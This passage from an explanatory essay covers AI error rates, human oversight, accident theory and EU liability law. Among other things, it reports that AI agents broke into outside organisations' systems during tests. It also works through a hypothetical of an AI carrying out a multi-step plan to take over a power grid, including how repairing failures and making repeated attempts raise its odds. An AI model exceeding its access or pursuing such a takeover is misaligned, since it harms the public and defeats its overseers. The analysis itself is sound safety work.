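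Adding a reviewer who checks different cases can help more than adding another of the same kind. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a 2026 simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, assumed that the AI could not detect some types of error. When reviewers checked only the cases it flagged, raising its detection of the other types from a low rate to 100 per cent increased the number of jurisdictions meeting their target from 17 to just 21. With perfect detection of those types, the number reached 27 when reviewers also checked some unflagged cases. Strong language models share many errors, so a second model may be a poor second reviewer.

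### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Programs that separate teams write for the same job can also fail together, as Butler and Finelli warned. In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson measured how often this happens. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

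The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but not always with rounded numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first also failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so they did not come from a single university's teaching.

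Knight and Leveson warned that they had studied only one small problem and that separate versions might still be worth having. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

Two versions of a program can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. Such a system is safe unless both programs make the same mistake, but it needs a safe state to fall back on, such as a train waiting at a red light. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps, and when they disagreed, the system disconnected and the crew followed backup procedures.

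### Watching a system that is usually right

A human reviewer's miss rate can vary with the AI's accuracy and the kind of error it makes, so it can't be assumed to stay at 10 per cent or any other figure. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which people looked for a letter T among similar shapes. In four of them, a simulated AI drew a box around what it took to be the T. Participants were less likely to notice the AI's errors when it was very accurate. They also found it harder to spot a T the AI had missed than a wrongly placed box, which at least gave them a place to check.

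A rise in the share of errors that a reviewer misses can cancel out an improvement in the AI. If the AI's errors in 10,000 tasks fall from 500 to 100, but the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent, 50 errors get through in both cases.

Experts have the same difficulty. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds with an AI's help. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in tests. During the study, the AI classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Even at the start, they did worse than the AI would have done alone.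 Only six said afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable.

Half of the physicians had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's, which the researchers had expected to help. In the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, this group scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the others. Their first judgements were as accurate as before, but every answer they changed to agree with the AI went from right to wrong.

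Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they left in place. Right after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults, but when the agent got a task right in between, they fixed only 1 of 11, though these samples are small. The agent's first attempt was right in only a third of the tasks, so people may do worse with an agent that rarely fails.

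Other studies are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), only 9.0 per cent of a sample of the public and 3.9 per cent of cadets at the West Point military academy followed incorrect AI advice. That experiment didn't test whether people notice a problem that the AI fails to mention. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists usually identified the model's hallucinations, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall with its help.

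A review of 106 experiments, described in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, helps reconcile these results. People with AI did better than people alone in 85 per cent of the studies. But on average the combination did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An AI assistant can therefore improve a doctor's work, even if having her supervise a more accurate AI makes the AI's results worse.

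Keeping reviewers attentive also costs money. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that this cost grows without limit as the AI improves if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output. Suppose checking a task takes effort that a reviewer values at 10 cents, and gives her a 90 per cent chance of catching an error she would otherwise miss. To make checking worthwhile, she would need a bonus of more than $11 for each correct output if the AI errs on one task in 100, and more than $1,100 if it errs on one in 10,000.

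An employer can plant known errors in the work being reviewed and pay reviewers for the ones they catch. Airports do something similar when their scanners show staff pictures of bags containing imaginary weapons. Planting errors makes them less rare, which should help people notice them, but it gives no practice with errors that the employer hasn't thought of.

### Limiting the harm of each error

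Developers can also reduce the harm from errors that reviewers miss by letting the system abstain and refer difficult cases to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach a reliability of 76 per cent. Presumably the second system was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

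A person who receives a referred case may still follow the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but made no clear difference on those it had got wrong, where they most needed help.

Another way is to make actions reversible. An agent that tidies a hard disk can move files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them. But restoring a file doesn't undo everything that happened while it was missing. If the payroll program ran without it, some staff may not have been paid.

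Developers can also release a system gradually. Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times a day, a new version makes a harmful error once in 10,000 uses, and the developer needs three days to notice. Releasing it to everyone at once leads to 3,000 harmful errors, but releasing it to 1 per cent of users first leads to 30. This works less well for rarer errors. An error that occurs once in 10 million uses would appear in the smaller release about once every hundred days, so the trial would probably end before anyone saw it.

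Finally, developers can learn from each other's failures. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) recommends that governments help companies share information about accidents and near misses. If there are a hundred near misses for every accident, near misses provide a hundred times as much evidence, without anyone being harmed. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, one company's report may help the others.

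### Are accidents normal?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable, whatever the precautions, in systems with two features. One is *complexity*, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can spend a week sorting out a problem, while operators at a nuclear power station may have only minutes.

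Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Other readings made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted.

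Extra safety equipment adds parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous systems with very few accidents. These *high-reliability organisations* included air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Their staff trained constantly, several people watched the same operation, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also encouraged people to report mistakes. In a story researchers in this field often retell, a seaman on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to land elsewhere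 until they found the tool, and the next day the officers held a ceremony to commend the seaman.

Both sides can be right about the accident rate, because an accident may be inevitable in the long run and still be very rare. They disagree more directly about whether extra checks reduce accidents or cause new ones. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to support high reliability theory, but Sagan found many close calls, some of which involved the safety measures themselves.

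Arnold and Toner think that speed and complexity, among other factors, also make AI accidents more likely. But developers of AI agents can often choose how tight the coupling is, for instance by having an agent wait for approval before it makes a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Copying the aircraft carriers may be harder, because their crews had years of experience with equipment that changed slowly, while companies replace their AI models every few months.

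### How good is good enough?

Perfection is a reasonable standard for a calculator's sums, but for most work it would rule out every available option, including people. The usual alternative is to require an AI system to be better than a human, but this standard depends on which human is meant. A system that is better than the average doctor is no improvement for a patient whose own doctor is better than the system.

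An average error rate also may not show how errors are spread over time. Suppose the doctors at each of 1,000 hospitals make a certain mistake on one day in 1,000. Then about one hospital a day has the problem, and its neighbours can help. If all the hospitals use the same AI system, and it makes the mistake everywhere on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 1,000 hospitals have the problem on the same day.

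Rarity alone isn't enough either. A system that errs once in 10 million uses still makes one error a day if it is used 10 million times a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the errors do. Suppose that 9,999 out of every 10,000 errors cost $100 each and the remaining one costs a billion dollars. The expensive error happens about once in 27 years, so it would hardly show in a count of errors, yet it accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total cost.

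If an error is irreversible, even the average loss can be misleading. A company that takes a 1 per cent chance of ruin every year has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, and once ruined, it has no later profits to make up the loss.

Aviation regulators set different limits for different degrees of harm. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, aircraft system failures that would significantly add to the crew's workload should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit for failures that would probably destroy the aircraft is about once in a billion hours.

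For serious harms, limits based on severity make more sense than a comparison with people, but testing can't show that an AI system meets the strictest limits. Developers can restrict what a system is able to do instead of relying on tests alone. An agent without the password to a database can't delete it, however badly the agent errs. Such restrictions make the agent less useful, and they prevent only harms that someone has thought of.

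### Does fallibility make a catastrophe more likely?

A mistake by a capable system can do more harm than one by a weak system, because people trust it with more. A clerk who misreads an instruction may affect only their own work, but thousands of copies of an AI agent can act on the same misreading within minutes. People also check a reliable system less carefully, so they discover its mistakes later. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and OpenAI took about a week to establish that its agents were probably responsible for one such attack.

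Fallibility can also prevent a catastrophe that depends on a long plan. Suppose a system is trying to take control of a country's power grid, and its plan has 500 steps that must all succeed. If it succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the plan is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

This protection is weaker than it looks. If the system can notice and repair nine out of ten failures, each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and the whole plan 61 per cent. A thousand independent attempts, each with a 0.7 per cent chance of success, would almost certainly include a success, unless an early failure alerted people in time to prevent the others. A plan that fails halfway can still cause a blackout.

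The two arguments are about different kinds of catastrophe, accidents and deliberate plans. Errors make an accident more likely, since one error in the wrong place may be enough to cause it, but they make a deliberate plan less likely to succeed because many steps have to go right. This protection shrinks as the system becomes more reliable. If failures on long tasks tend to resemble industrial accidents, as Hägele and colleagues inferred, accidents deserve more attention, though large accidents can be catastrophes too.

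### What European law expects

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require AI systems to be infallible. Under Article 9, providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications, must reduce the risks until the remaining, or *residual*, risk is acceptable. Under Article 15, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must state in the instructions. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for either requirement.

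Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every regime relies on. The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on a system. But awareness may not prevent over-reliance. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones.

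For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. A second person helps if the first was careless, but much less if the suspect and an innocent person look the same in the photograph.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

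A person who seeks compensation for negligence has to show that someone took too little care, while a person who seeks it for a defective product has to show that the product wasn't safe enough. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) trace the difference to a 1957 American case in which a driver had hit a pedestrian who was crossing improperly. The court remarked that a driver is not a mechanical robot capable of avoiding such an accident, which suggests that a robot would have to meet the stricter standard. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable, which makes it hard for victims to prove either carelessness or a defect.

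The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new law on defective products, treats software as a product. It defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so one error doesn't automatically make a system defective. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume one as long as the victim shows that it is likely, though the company can try to rebut this. The directive covers injuries, private property and personal data, but not purely financial losses, so someone who loses her savings by following a chatbot's advice would need to rely on other laws.

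A company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. If the defect was discoverable, the company can't excuse itself by saying it never looked. As worded, the defence also doesn't seem to protect a company just because nobody could have predicted the particular accident. For example, a developer that knows its software sometimes invents drug doses could hardly use the defence because it didn't know which patient would receive a wrong one.

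A case like KataGo's would be harder. Suppose researchers discovered a weakness in a medical program only by training a second program to attack it. The company could say that nobody had known of the weakness, and the victim could reply that the method for finding it already existed. The relevant period can also extend beyond the release for as long as the manufacturer keeps control of the product, for example by supplying updates, so the company may have to take later discoveries into account.

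The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older products. Member states don't all have to allow the defence. They may keep existing rules that make companies pay even for undiscoverable defects, if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new rules of this kind, but only for specific categories of product and for reasons of public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all, and Spain did not allow it for food and medicines. If such differences continue, patients harmed by the same undiscoverable defect could have different rights to compensation in different countries.
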